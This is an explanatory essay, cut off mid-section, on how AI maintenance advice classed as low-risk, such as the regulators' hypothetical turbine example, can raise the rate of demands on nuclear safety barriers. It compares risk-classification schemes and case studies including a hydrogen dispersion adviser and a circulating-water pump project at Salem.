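# How low-stakes AI advice can erode safety margins held elsewhere in a system

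## Initiating events, safety barriers and the turbine example

Low-stakes AI advice is advice from an artificial intelligence system that people class as low-risk because a person decides whether to act on it and because bad advice would not directly harm anyone. An example is a suggestion about which pumps to service this year, provided the pumps have no role in keeping the plant safe. Such advice can still raise the risk of an accident by making upsets more frequent. The equipment and people that stop upsets from becoming accidents nearly always succeed, but each has some chance of failing every time an upset occurs.

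In their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe one way this could happen. An operator uses an AI system in the turbine plant of a nuclear reactor to analyse maintenance data and determine which tasks could be reduced. The plant does less maintenance, and the turbine becomes more likely to trip spuriously, that is, to shut down automatically without real need. The turbine trips lead to reactor trips, and the reactor's safety systems have to act more often, which the regulators call "undue demand on the reactor safety systems".

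The turbine example is hypothetical, with no named plant or figures, and the regulators' paper carries a disclaimer that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. The example matters mostly because of who wrote it. According to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), international regulators had never worked together on principles for AI in the nuclear sector before this paper. The NRC still presented the paper on a web page last reviewed in November 2026. The NRC's newer project with France and Germany covers a different use of AI, processing the language of documents such as event reports. The three regulators placed the turbine example in the low-significance half of a chart that sorts AI systems by the significance of their failure and by their autonomy. They added that AI could affect safety there as a "secondary consideration" that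 existing engineering practices may not reveal.

### From the turbine to the reactor

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water in a closed primary circuit carries heat from the nuclear fuel to steam generators. The heat boils a separate supply of water there, and the steam drives a turbine coupled to an electrical generator. A turbine trip rapidly closes the valves that admit steam to the turbine, protecting it against faults such as overspeed, heavy vibration or a loss of lubricating oil. A trip is spurious when a failed sensor or worn relay triggers it even though the turbine could have kept running.

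When the steam valves shut, the turbine stops taking heat from the reactor, but the reactor keeps producing it, so temperature and pressure in the primary circuit rise. In many plants, a turbine trip at high power triggers a reactor shutdown. Some plants can send the steam past the turbine to a condenser and keep the reactor running, at least at lower power. How often turbine trips shut down the reactor therefore depends on the plant's design and its power level at the time.

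The NRC's *Scram* (2007) defines a scram, or reactor trip, as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods. The rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The reactor protection system triggers their insertion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes this system as an array of sensors, wires and relays that monitors conditions in the plant. A common arrangement uses four sensors for a single signal, such as low water in the reactor vessel. Having several sensors and trip channels lets staff test the system while the reactor runs and prevents one broken sensor from causing an unnecessary shutdown. When the system acts, the rods are fully inserted within a few seconds. CNSC, ONR and NRC used reactor protection systems to illustrate plain automation, which acts on fixed rules when a measurement passes a set limit.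 The maintenance AI in the turbine example is not connected to the reactor protection system.

After the reactor shuts down, radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, and other systems must remove that heat for days. So one spurious trip in the turbine hall requires the plant's safety equipment to do at least two things: stop the chain reaction and then keep the fuel cool.

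Engineers nevertheless do not class the turbine as safety equipment, with good reason. In its 2013 glossary of risk-assessment terms, the NRC reserves the label "safety-related" for equipment, procedures and controls that a plant relies on during and after the events its designers planned for, such as those that shut the reactor down and keep it shut down. The turbine makes electricity, and if it stops, other systems can shut down and cool the reactor without it. The label therefore depends on whether a machine must work after an upset, not on how often it causes one.

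Regulators knew that a neglected turbine could lead to a reactor scram long before anyone proposed AI for maintenance. The US Maintenance Rule requires plant owners to monitor how effective their maintenance is. According to the NRC (1997), the rule covered safety-related equipment and some other equipment, including any whose failure could cause a scram or set off a safety-related system. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Maintenance Effectiveness* lists minimizing scrams and unnecessary actuations of safety systems among the aims. The regulators' example adds a new way for the neglect to begin, with software that lists maintenance tasks that look superfluous.

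### Defence in depth

A spurious turbine trip does not endanger anyone by itself. The NRC counts turbine generator trips among the events that a plant's design must allow for, and plants routinely withstand them because of defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. The NRC has no approved formal definition of the term, but its glossary lists several senses that engineers have given it over time. These include the three physical enclosures around the radioactive material (the metal cladding of the fuel, the boundary of the primary circuit and the containment building), the use of successive measures to prevent an accident or limit its effects, and the use of redundant and diverse equipment.

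The second sense, successive measures, is the useful one here. A safety barrier is any equipment, procedure or person whose task is to stop an upset from becoming an accident. After a turbine trip, the barriers include the protection system, the pumps that feed cooling water, and the crew who step in if the pumps fail. Good turbine maintenance acts earlier, by preventing the upset, so it is in effect a layer of protection even though it isn't listed as safety equipment.

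When safety layers make up for one another, a weakened outer layer can be hard to notice, because the inner ones take over and the plant ends up in the same safe condition as before. Staff see a lost day of generation and perhaps a repair bill, but no accident and possibly nothing they would call a safety problem.

### Event trees and fault trees

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the standard way to connect upsets with barriers. Analysts list the accident sequences a plant could suffer and estimate how often each would occur. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the method probabilistic safety assessment, and in its 2024 guide the analysis begins with a set of initiating events. An initiating event disturbs normal operation and either can lead directly to reactor core damage or, like a turbine trip, requires a successful response to prevent it.

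Analysts rely mainly on two diagrams, the event tree and the fault tree, and the NRC explains both with a parachute jump. The event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event, in this case the jump. The main chute opens or fails, and if it fails, the reserve chute opens or fails. Of the three possible outcomes, only the one in which both chutes fail kills the jumper. Each failure in the event tree has its own fault tree, which traces the failure back to its possible causes. The reserve chute might fail because it is tangled, the rip cord is broken, or the device that opens it automatically has a dead battery.

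A small event tree for the turbine example, much simpler than any that a plant would use, begins with a spurious turbine trip at full power in a pressurised water reactor. It asks whether the reactor trips, then whether feedwater still reaches the steam generators, and then, if it does not, whether the crew can cool the core by "feed and bleed". In feed and bleed, pumps inject cool water into the reactor while the heated water leaves through open relief valves. Four paths lead out of the trip:

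- The reactor trips and feedwater flows. The plant settles into a safe, stable state, as it does after almost every turbine trip.
- The reactor trips, feedwater fails, and feed and bleed works. The core stays intact, after a much worse day.
- The reactor trips, feedwater fails, and feed and bleed fails as well. The fuel overheats and the core suffers damage.
- The reactor does not trip. Analysts call this an anticipated transient without scram and follow it in a tree of its own, which turns on other means of stopping the chain reaction.

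Each question in the event tree has its own fault tree. Feedwater can fail because the pumps do not start, a valve sticks, someone left the valve closed after a test, or the pumps lose electrical power. Loss of power may also disable other barriers, and the analyst has to include such dependencies in both kinds of tree. The IAEA describes a widespread practice of linking small event trees to large fault trees, so that the overall sequence of events stays readable while the fault trees contain the detail.

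In the event tree, the initiating event has a frequency, measured in events per year, and each later branch has a probability. Multiplying the frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path. If turbine trips double and the branch probabilities stay the same, every path that starts with a turbine trip becomes twice as frequent, including the one that ends in core damage. The plant's total risk less than doubles, because turbine trips are only one of many initiating events, and the increase may be very small if the later barriers are very reliable.

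*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed adapting both diagrams to the risks of advanced AI itself, but in the turbine case the AI need not appear in the tree at all. The IAEA advises analysts to group initiating events that unfold in the same way and need the same response. A trip caused by a worn-out relay would normally fall into the same group as a trip caused by a relay that nobody inspected, on the software's advice. The advice therefore changes the frequency of the initiating event but not the structure of the tree.

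Analysts also give credit to ordinary equipment that can help after an upset, even though it has no safety classification. Losing the main feedwater pumps, for example, starts an upset, but the pumps can also help end one if they are available. Advice to service them less could therefore raise both the frequency of the upset that starts the event tree and the probability of failure at one of the tree's branches, and these two effects multiply.

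### Challenge, margin and load shift

A challenge is one occasion on which a safety barrier has to work. In functional-safety standards, the engineering rules for automatic protection equipment, the term is "demand". The challenge rate is the number of challenges to a barrier per year from all sources. For the reactor protection system, these sources include turbine trips, loss of feedwater and loss of the outside power supply.

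Engineers use the term safety margin mostly for physical capacity. The NRC defines it as extra capacity in a design to cope with conditions beyond those expected, and illustrates it with the pressure inside a containment building. The building can withstand more than the regulatory limit, and a designer may keep normal pressure below that limit, so there is margin on both sides of the limit. But a barrier can also run short of margin because it is needed too often. Here, safety margin therefore means the distance between the load a barrier or system actually bears and the load at which it would fail or exceed its accepted risk. Suppose a plant's accepted risk allows for two turbine trips a year, and the turbine trips once. The margin is one trip a year. If the plant cuts maintenance and the turbine now trips twice a year, the margin is gone, although every barrier still works and no component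 has come near its physical limit.

A load shift is a change in one part of a system that makes barriers in another part work more often or harder. In the regulators' example, the protection system and the cooling pumps have to do more because the turbine department does less. Components can degrade with use as well as with age. The NRC notes that a PRA generally does not model this ageing explicitly, though analysts sometimes assume that the failure probabilities reflect it. An analyst who raises the frequency of trips but leaves the failure probabilities unchanged may therefore miss part of the added load.

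AI advice can also reduce the load on safety barriers. In workshops held by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, regulators, plant operators and technologists examined an AI application that detects anomalies in a plant's operating data. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that they saw potential for wider safety margins and earlier detection of deviations, along with a need to maintain defence in depth. Software that catches a failing bearing before the turbine trips reduces the load on the reactor's barriers. Whether AI advice increases or reduces that load depends on what it leads people to do, and on whether anyone counts the consequences outside the department that receives it.

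### Direct and indirect harm

Advice does direct harm when acting on it causes the accident. For example, an AI system recommends too high an opening pressure for a relief valve, the staff adopt it, and a vessel bursts. The advice, the decision and the damage all concern the same piece of equipment, so a reviewer who asked what would happen if the recommendation were wrong would have had a fair chance of foreseeing the accident.

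Indirect harm happens when the advice uses up the safety margin of a barrier that someone else is responsible for. The turbine manager in the regulators' example sees fewer work orders and lower costs, and may judge, correctly, that an occasional extra trip costs less than the maintenance did. But extra trips place more demands on the protection system and the cooling pumps, and the people responsible for reactor safety, who own that equipment, may never have heard of the software. No accident follows unless one of their barriers also fails. If one does, the investigation will begin with that barrier, and investigators will find it hard to connect the failure to maintenance that somebody cancelled two years earlier in another building.

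CNSC, ONR and NRC concluded from their example that deploying AI could increase risk unexpectedly and that the operator would have to manage the increase proportionately. They did not explain how an operator would detect the increase, or claim that their chart could measure it. This leaves open how anyone could notice a load shift of this kind while the barriers are still holding, and how large it could get. At a single plant, where trips are rare, a doubled trip rate could be mistaken for bad luck for years. Whether that delay matters depends on how much margin the barriers had at the start.

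## Why advice is classed as low-risk and what the classification misses

The first chance to notice a load shift comes before the software is in use, when somebody decides how closely to examine it. Regulators, standards bodies and legislators have written several schemes for that decision. Most rate an AI by how serious its failure would be and how much it decides without a person. Advice about turbine maintenance scores low on both counts, because a wrong recommendation hurts nobody by itself and an engineer can reject it. Few of the schemes account for how often the advice will cause other equipment to operate.

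### The four-region chart

The chart by CNSC, ONR and NRC plots failure significance against autonomy and has four regions. Failures in regions one and two would have little or no effect on safety. In region one, people make the decisions with the AI's help, while in region two the AI makes them, with a person supervising or hardly involved. Failures in regions three and four could significantly affect safety. Region three includes AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems, where people can verify the output before they act on it. In region four, which includes AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, people may not have time to verify the output.

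The turbine adviser belongs in region one, where the regulators see room for more flexible deployment. If the operator used the same software on the reactor's emergency cooling pumps, it would move to region three, because it would then be helping to maintain a safety system. That makes sense, since the pumps have to work in an accident. But bad advice about either the pumps or the turbine can make core damage more likely. The significance axis reflects the greater chance that neglected pumps will fail when the plant needs them, but it leaves out the fact that a neglected turbine makes the plant need them more often.

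The regulators were aware of this, since they used the turbine example to show an indirect effect on safety. They also cited a "key safety principle" that reactor protection systems should not be "unduly stressed". An assessor applying that principle could count extra reactor trips as a failure of the AI and move the adviser up the chart. But the assessor would have to trace the path from cancelled inspections to the protection system before classifying the software, and a low classification is often the reason nobody does that kind of analysis.

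The same paper lists other factors for classifying an AI tool, including whether it could introduce a software fault or miss an existing one, and whether someone can check its output another way. The turbine adviser does fairly well here too, because it writes no plant software and an engineer can review each task it proposes to drop. But reviewing tasks one at a time does not give the plant's new trip rate, which depends on all the tasks the plant has dropped. Fifty cancellations that each look harmless could together add a trip a year.

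For region three, the regulators also warn of common-cause failure if several reactors use the same AI. The warning applies equally to region one, because a flaw in a popular maintenance adviser could raise the trip rate at every plant that followed its advice.

### Autonomy levels

The regulators refer readers to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261), for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, for the terms on the autonomy axis. The plan has four levels of AI use: insight, collaboration, operation and full autonomy. At the first two levels, a person decides with the machine assisting or augmenting. At the third, the machine decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it needs no human intervention. While the plan was still a draft, Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) reported that the NRC's regulatory measures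 would vary with the level.

The boundary between levels 1 and 2 matters most for the turbine adviser. The plan describes level 1 as AI for purposes such as optimisation and business processes that would not affect plant safety or control. At level 2, the AI's recommendations could affect safety or control, and a person vets them and carries them out. An assessor will choose level 1 if they go by the turbine's non-safety label, but level 2 if they follow a spurious trip through to the reactor. Choosing a level therefore requires judging whether the advice could affect plant safety or control, which a load shift makes difficult.

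Low autonomy does reduce some risks. As CNSC, ONR and NRC point out, people have less time to respond to AI faults when the machine makes more of the decision. The turbine manager has weeks to reject a bad suggestion, whereas an operator supervising an automatic controller may have seconds. The extra time helps only if the manager or someone else uses it to consider the reactor as well as the turbine.

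### The usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Functional safety has a scheme that does mention the challenge rate. In the technical report TR 5469, ISO/IEC (2024), the two main international standards bodies for technology, set out an example of how to classify AI by its relation to a safety function, meaning a task such as shutting a machine down before it hurts someone. It has six usage levels:

- A1: the AI is part of a safety-relevant system and can make that system's decisions automatically.
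- A2: the AI is part of such a system but cannot make its decisions. It may only run diagnostics, for instance.
- B1: engineers use the AI only while developing the system, and the function they develop with it can make automated decisions.
- B2: engineers use the AI only during development, and the function cannot make automated decisions.
- C: the AI "is not part of a functional safety function" but "can have an indirect impact on the function".
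- D: the AI has no role in a safety function and cannot affect one, because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the "demand rate" on a safety system. The demand rate is the same as the challenge rate, so this is a load shift, though the report doesn't use that term. The turbine adviser closely matches the level C description. The report's example of level D is separation by a "sandbox" or "hypervisor", software that keeps one program from interfering with another.

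The level matters in practice because the report combines it with a technology class. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no adequate methods are known. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in class II than class I. At level C, there is no known way to reduce the risk of a class III system enough. At level D, a system of any class can go ahead under existing concepts, and it may keep learning in service, which level C rules out. A developer with a hard-to-verify model therefore has a strong incentive to argue for level D.

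Level C describes the right effect, but two things limit its use for the turbine. First, the report covers only AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. Software that suggests turbine maintenance does none of these, so its buyer may never open the document. Second, the level does not measure the size of the effect. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, objected in its critique of the draft, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, that the usage levels took no account of the actual risk from the whole system and its application. The objection still holds for the published version. An adviser that adds one challenge to a barrier in ten years and one that adds a challenge every month are both at level C, whether the barrier protects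 a packaging machine or a reactor.

The technical report only informs, but its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Comments on the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute, gives the scope of the main part, which lists the same three uses of AI as before. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as a guide for people who develop safety-related systems that integrate AI. Given that scope, people who write and buy maintenance software are unlikely to see the specification as meant for them.

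### A hydrogen adviser at level D

The line between levels C and D is easy to misjudge, even for specialists in safety engineering. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) designed an adviser for operators who oversee the transfer of compressed hydrogen from shore to a ship's tank. Hydrogen can burn at concentrations from 4 to 75 per cent in air. If the sensors detect more than the lower limit, an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. The shutdown runs on conventional logic, without AI. The adviser forecasts how a leak will spread, so that operators can act earlier.

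It first uses seven small neural networks to estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, then predicts the concentration at points throughout the space, with a range of uncertainty. When the forecast approaches the lower limit, the display recommends measures such as slower pumping, ventilation or water sprinklers, and an operator decides whether to take them. The researchers trained and tested the models on 22 experiments and 10 computer simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. They call the result a proof of concept that would need retraining for a real ship.

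Flehmig and colleagues assign the adviser to level D, on their own reading of TR 5469, because it is separate from the emergency shutdown. This separation is valuable because the valves will still close at the limit if the adviser crashes or produces nonsense. But the adviser exists to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, which are costly and disruptive. If it works, it lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which is ISO/IEC's own example of level C. The adviser also fits the description, in a note to level C, of AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk.

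If the shutdown is the only thing that can stop a leak from becoming an accident, the accident frequency is roughly the number of times a year the shutdown is needed, multiplied by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. Wiring the shutdown separately keeps the AI's faults from affecting the PFD, but it does not control how often the shutdown is needed, which depends on what operators do with the AI's advice.

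The adviser could raise or lower this number. Early warnings should reduce it, but the neural networks severely underestimated leaks of more than about 1 gram per second, for which they had little training data. The researchers acknowledge that the system "would underestimate hazards when the leak is most severe". An operator who might otherwise have slowed the pumping at the first sign of hydrogen might wait if the forecast was reassuring, and the shutdown would then have to deal with the leak. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because the researchers tested the forecasts against recorded data but did not test how operators responded to them.

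The forecast errors are large enough to matter for such decisions. With both stages running, the average error on the test data was about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen concentration, and hydrogen's lower flammable limit is 4 per cent. The readings in those tests averaged about 10 per cent, so the error may be smaller near the limit.

The adviser also works from copies of the shutdown's own sensor readings. Copying protects the shutdown from the adviser, but a faulty sensor can mislead both. A sensor that reads low could delay the shutdown and also make the forecast look safer than it should. The proposed input check looks for missing values, wrong formats and flat signals, so a slowly drifting sensor might pass. Another component is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, but according to the paper, both it and the input check still require concrete implementation.

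Flehmig and colleagues argue that separation contains the risk from bad forecasts, since the shutdown acts at the limit whatever the adviser predicts, and this is true whenever the shutdown works. The adviser may well make hydrogen transfers safer overall. A trial that counted shutdowns with and without it could show whether it does, but Level D gives the adviser's developers no reason to run one.

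### Car components rated "QM"

The car industry has more experience with what happens after a component receives a low rating. Under its functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by the severity of the injuries, the driver's exposure to the situation and how easily the driver can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A is "QM", for quality management, which means ordinary quality processes are enough.

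*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2026) argues that engineers often leave QM components out of safety analysis. Its example is hands-off driving, in which the car steers itself on motorways while the driver remains responsible. An AI perception system decides whether the car is on a suitable road. If the system mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it, the car could offer to steer, and if the driver accepts, it could leave its lane and hit something.

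The paper rates this hazard as severe injury, low exposure and normally controllable, which gives QM. One step more exposure would have made it ASIL A. The paper also gives a reason for not treating the hazard as safety-relevant, which is that the driver must make sure the road is suitable. It then analyses the same case under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a system has no fault but does not perform well enough. The severity and controllability ratings were the same, but this analysis required the remaining risk to be assessed. The rest of the example assumes that this risk is too high. The paper has no crash data, so it is evidence of a gap between the two methods, not of how dangerous the feature is.

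This hazard is also more direct than the turbine's, since the AI's error leads to the crash within seconds. Both cases are rated low-risk because a person stands between the AI and the harm, and the assessor counts that person as a safeguard. But hands-off driving weakens the safeguard its rating depends on, because it encourages drivers to stop steering, and they may not know which roads the feature can handle.

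### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The second half of that definition could cover the turbine adviser if harm caused through extra reactor trips counts.

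Recital 55 in the Act's introduction, however, describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, and gives the examples of water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. A maintenance adviser does not directly protect either, so its provider, who makes the initial classification, would probably conclude that it is not high-risk.

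The exemptions in Article 6(3) apply only to systems that would otherwise be high-risk because of their listed use. Such a system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision, and if it also does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or prepares for a later assessment. A provider who had accepted that the turbine adviser was a safety component could still argue that it only prepares the engineer's decision. That argument would be weak for software that a plant buys to shorten its maintenance list. The provider would have to document the reasoning, but the Act does not require anyone to estimate the effect on safety systems elsewhere.

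The duties for this category were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The delay would change little for the turbine adviser if it falls outside the category.

### The case for relying on independent back-ups

Many safety engineers would defend the low risk classes on the grounds that the AI does not have to be safe if strong, independent systems stand behind it. Bye (2026), of the Halden project, an international research programme in Norway on people and technology in control rooms, makes this argument about nuclear power in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. He starts from the three questions of risk analysis: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Engineers can answer the first two by limiting the AI's inputs and outputs so that tests cover its intended use. Back-up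 safety systems deal with the consequences, so the safety claim rests on these conventional systems.

Bye's example is a machine-learning program that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a conventional controller could not do the job. Once trained, the program worked perfectly, and a separate safety system could have stepped in if it had failed. A plant designed to stay safe when the AI is wrong does not need the AI to be extremely reliable. Bye notes that nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million, and Flehmig and colleagues concede that models trained on data cannot reach the rates that safety functions require.

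He is also fairly relaxed about AI for maintenance. It works outside the control loop, the functions that directly influence the plant from moment to moment, so it faces lighter regulation. Engineers also have more time to consider its output. But he says maintenance can introduce hidden failures that affect safety, and he asks what criteria would show that a system is really confined to work outside the loop.

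That last question is the difficult one for the turbine adviser. The tank controller sends a signal to a valve. If the signal is wrong, the level soon changes, and a test can count how often the safety system has to act. The adviser produces a list of tasks, which takes effect through people's decisions, perhaps years later. Its developers can confine the software completely without confining those effects. The back-up systems also have a small chance of failing each time they have to act, and the plant's risk estimate assumes this will happen a certain number of times a year. A safety claim that relies on the back-ups is therefore sound only while the number of times they have to act stays close to the assumed number.

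Treating every adviser like safety software would be a poor remedy. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that AI can analyse far more data than conventional methods, which could help operators manage plant risks. They also describe AI that takes people away from hazardous work in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material. There, the lower radiation dose could outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the containment. Turbine servicing sometimes introduces the faults it is meant to prevent, so an adviser that removes unnecessary work might reduce trips. Under TR 5469, a class III adviser at level C would have no accepted way forward even if it lowered the challenge rate, and blocking it would leave the plant with more challenges than necessary. It would be better to scrutinise the adviser's effect on the challenge rate, and reasonable to go easy on software that demonstrably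 lowers it.

### Rules that start from the equipment

The US Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, already selects equipment partly by its effect on how often safety systems are called on. Besides safety-related equipment, it covers other equipment if the plant relies on it to limit accidents or uses it in emergency procedures, if its failure could prevent safety-related equipment from working, or if its failure could cause a reactor scram or activate a safety-related system. The last criterion, in paragraph (b)(2)(iii), brings in much of a turbine plant, including the valves and relays whose maintenance an AI system might propose to cut.

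The rule applies to structures, systems and components, and software that draws up a task list does not clearly fit that description. Plants identify the equipment covered on the third ground largely from their safety analyses and from past scrams at their own and similar sites. New maintenance software would appear in neither, so the rule would reach it only through its effects on equipment. Plant owners have to monitor the covered equipment against goals, or show that preventive maintenance keeps its performance under control. If the turbine starts to trip too often, the owner has to correct the maintenance, whether a person or software recommended it.

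By then the extra challenges have already happened. The rule does require owners to assess and manage the added risk before they carry out maintenance, such as the risk from taking a pump out of service, but cancelling maintenance does not trigger that assessment. Owners must also balance preventing failures against the time that equipment spends out of service for maintenance. This is a sensible aim, but a vendor can also cite it to argue for less maintenance.

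A UK principle addresses challenges even more directly. Under Principle ESR.9 in ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which guide its inspectors, control systems should respond to normal disturbances in the plant without causing demands on safety systems. A turbine controller that overreacts to a small change in load and trips the machine would clearly go against this. A maintenance adviser controls nothing, so the principle does not cover it as written. The broader principle stated by CNSC, ONR and NRC is that nothing should unduly stress the protection systems. That would cover the adviser, but it appears in a paper that is neither a requirement nor guidance.

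In June 2023 the NRC began a review of whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides can cope with AI. The Southwest Research Institute did the review, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the results came out in October 2024. In its summary of the results, the NRC calls the framework "generally sufficient" but adds that clarification or more guidance may help in some areas, including periodic testing, monitoring and reporting.

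The turbine stays under the Maintenance Rule whether an engineer or an AI system chooses its maintenance tasks, so no new rule is needed to keep it there. But a framework can accommodate AI without requiring anyone to look for the AI's indirect effects. Monitoring the accuracy of the advice would not reveal those effects unless somebody also counted trips.

The NRC's follow-up has concentrated on guidance. Matt Dennis, the agency's senior data scientist, who co-wrote the paper with the turbine example, said in February 2025 that existing regulations were flexible enough to adapt to AI. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the agency was nevertheless considering more specific requirements. At a public workshop that September, Dennis presented recommendations on developing such guidance (*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working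 Group*, 2025).

How a plant describes its software can affect who reviews it. The *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, explains that the use of an AI system determines which regulations apply, and that optimising maintenance intervals may fall under different regulations from training staff. A plant that records its turbine adviser as a tool for cutting costs has little reason to send it to the engineers who run the Maintenance Rule programme, so they may learn of it only when they investigate a scram.

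## How a maintenance AI comes to recommend too little maintenance

In the regulators' example, the software recommended dropping tasks that the turbine turned out to need. A real maintenance adviser could make the same mistake without any fault in its code. It learns from plant records that make maintenance look less useful than it is, and its developers usually set it to reduce a measure of cost that omits the load on safety barriers.

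### From plant records to maintenance advice

Software of this kind works mainly from work orders, sensor data and condition reports. A work order describes a repair or preventive maintenance job, often in a technician's shorthand. Preventive maintenance means inspecting, servicing or replacing equipment before it fails. Sensors measure things such as vibration, temperature and motor current. Staff write condition reports about anything that looks wrong, such as a leaking valve or a missing label. The plant's corrective action programme then sorts the reports by importance and assigns the follow-up work.

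The software might use these records to predict whether a pump is healthy, what is wrong with it if it isn't, and how likely it is to fail before its next service. It might then recommend servicing the pump less often, replacing fixed service dates with sensor monitoring, or postponing a job until a later shutdown. An early error carries through to the recommendation. If the software misreads a work order about a seized bearing as routine cleaning, its forecast counts one failure too few, and a longer service interval looks safer than it is.

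### AI tools in US nuclear plants

Most US reactors now use AI in some form. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which reported that nearly all of the 94 reactors had been offered AI that year and most had accepted.

Much of this is document search. The Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one part answers questions using regulations and technical reports, and another finds accounts of similar past events in the industry. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* adds that NIVA draws on proprietary material, including operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. The company's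 other product, Neutron, searches a single plant's documents, including its maintenance history. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* reported that Diablo Canyon in California installed Neutron first, and that the plant's owner hoped to cut document searches from hours to seconds.

Nuclearn, a company with more than 65 US partners, sells tools that come closer to maintenance decisions. Its founders told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that they began with document automation, repetitive risk assessments and screening for the corrective action programme. They also said that maintenance planners use the platform to streamline "outage scope planning", which means deciding which jobs staff will do during a planned shutdown.

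IEEE Spectrum reported that the NIVA and Nuclearn language models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". In a Chinese report on the article, 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says that nobody would want a machine to make decisions that could affect operations, and that people will stay involved for a very long time.

These tools do not control equipment, but some of their outputs can affect its condition. If software ranks a condition report as minor, the repair may wait for months. A job that drops off the outage list may wait until the next refuelling, which at many plants is 18 months away. A search tool can also bias a decision. An engineer who wants to skip an inspection might search for failures that the inspection would have caught, and find few because plants have been doing the inspection. Nuclearn's founders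 stress that users can trace every citation to its source, but failures that maintenance prevented leave no record to cite.

The best-documented attempt to use AI to help decide how often to service a pump comes from a plant in New Jersey.

### The circulating-water project at Salem

At the two Salem reactors, the circulating water system pumps brackish water through a condenser, where steam leaving the turbine turns back into water. If too many of the pumps stop, the condenser loses its vacuum and the turbine trips. The operators then also lose one of the usual ways of handling a trip, which is to send surplus steam to the condenser.

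The plant's owner, PSEG Nuclear, worked with Idaho National Laboratory (INL) and the engineering firm PKMJ to reduce the cost of maintaining the system. *Integrated Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance Capability and Automated Platform* (Goss, Diggans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team chose it. PSEG ruled out the main turbine, the feedwater pumps and other equipment whose failure would cause a large loss of generation. The team then picked the service water pumps, but dropped them because their safety classification meant that fitting new sensors would require a detailed engineering modification. It also screened out "single point vulnerabilities", parts whose failure alone can trip a plant. That left the circulating water pumps, which have no safety classification, stand in buildings of their own, and had expensive overhauls coming up.

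This careful way of choosing a pilot kept the experiment away from equipment that could do direct harm. It also led the team to equipment that affects safety indirectly, where a load shift is easiest to miss.

#### Data and model

The team collected 303 repair orders and 419 preventive maintenance orders from 2009 to 2019 for twelve pumps and their motors. A neural network labelled each order "Failure", "Degradation" or "Other" based on its description. The plant's experts estimated how long preventive jobs took, because the logged start and end times were unreliable. The team also fitted wireless vibration sensors.

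INL's researchers then built a risk model in which a pump and its motor are always in one of three states: running, under repair, or undergoing preventive maintenance. Historical rates govern the moves between states. At Unit 1, a pump set went about 2,770 hours between repairs and 15,600 hours between preventive jobs. From these rates and the average length of each job, the model gives the share of time spent in each state, and from that an hourly profit:

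profit = $34 × (share running) − $134 × (share in repair + share in preventive maintenance)

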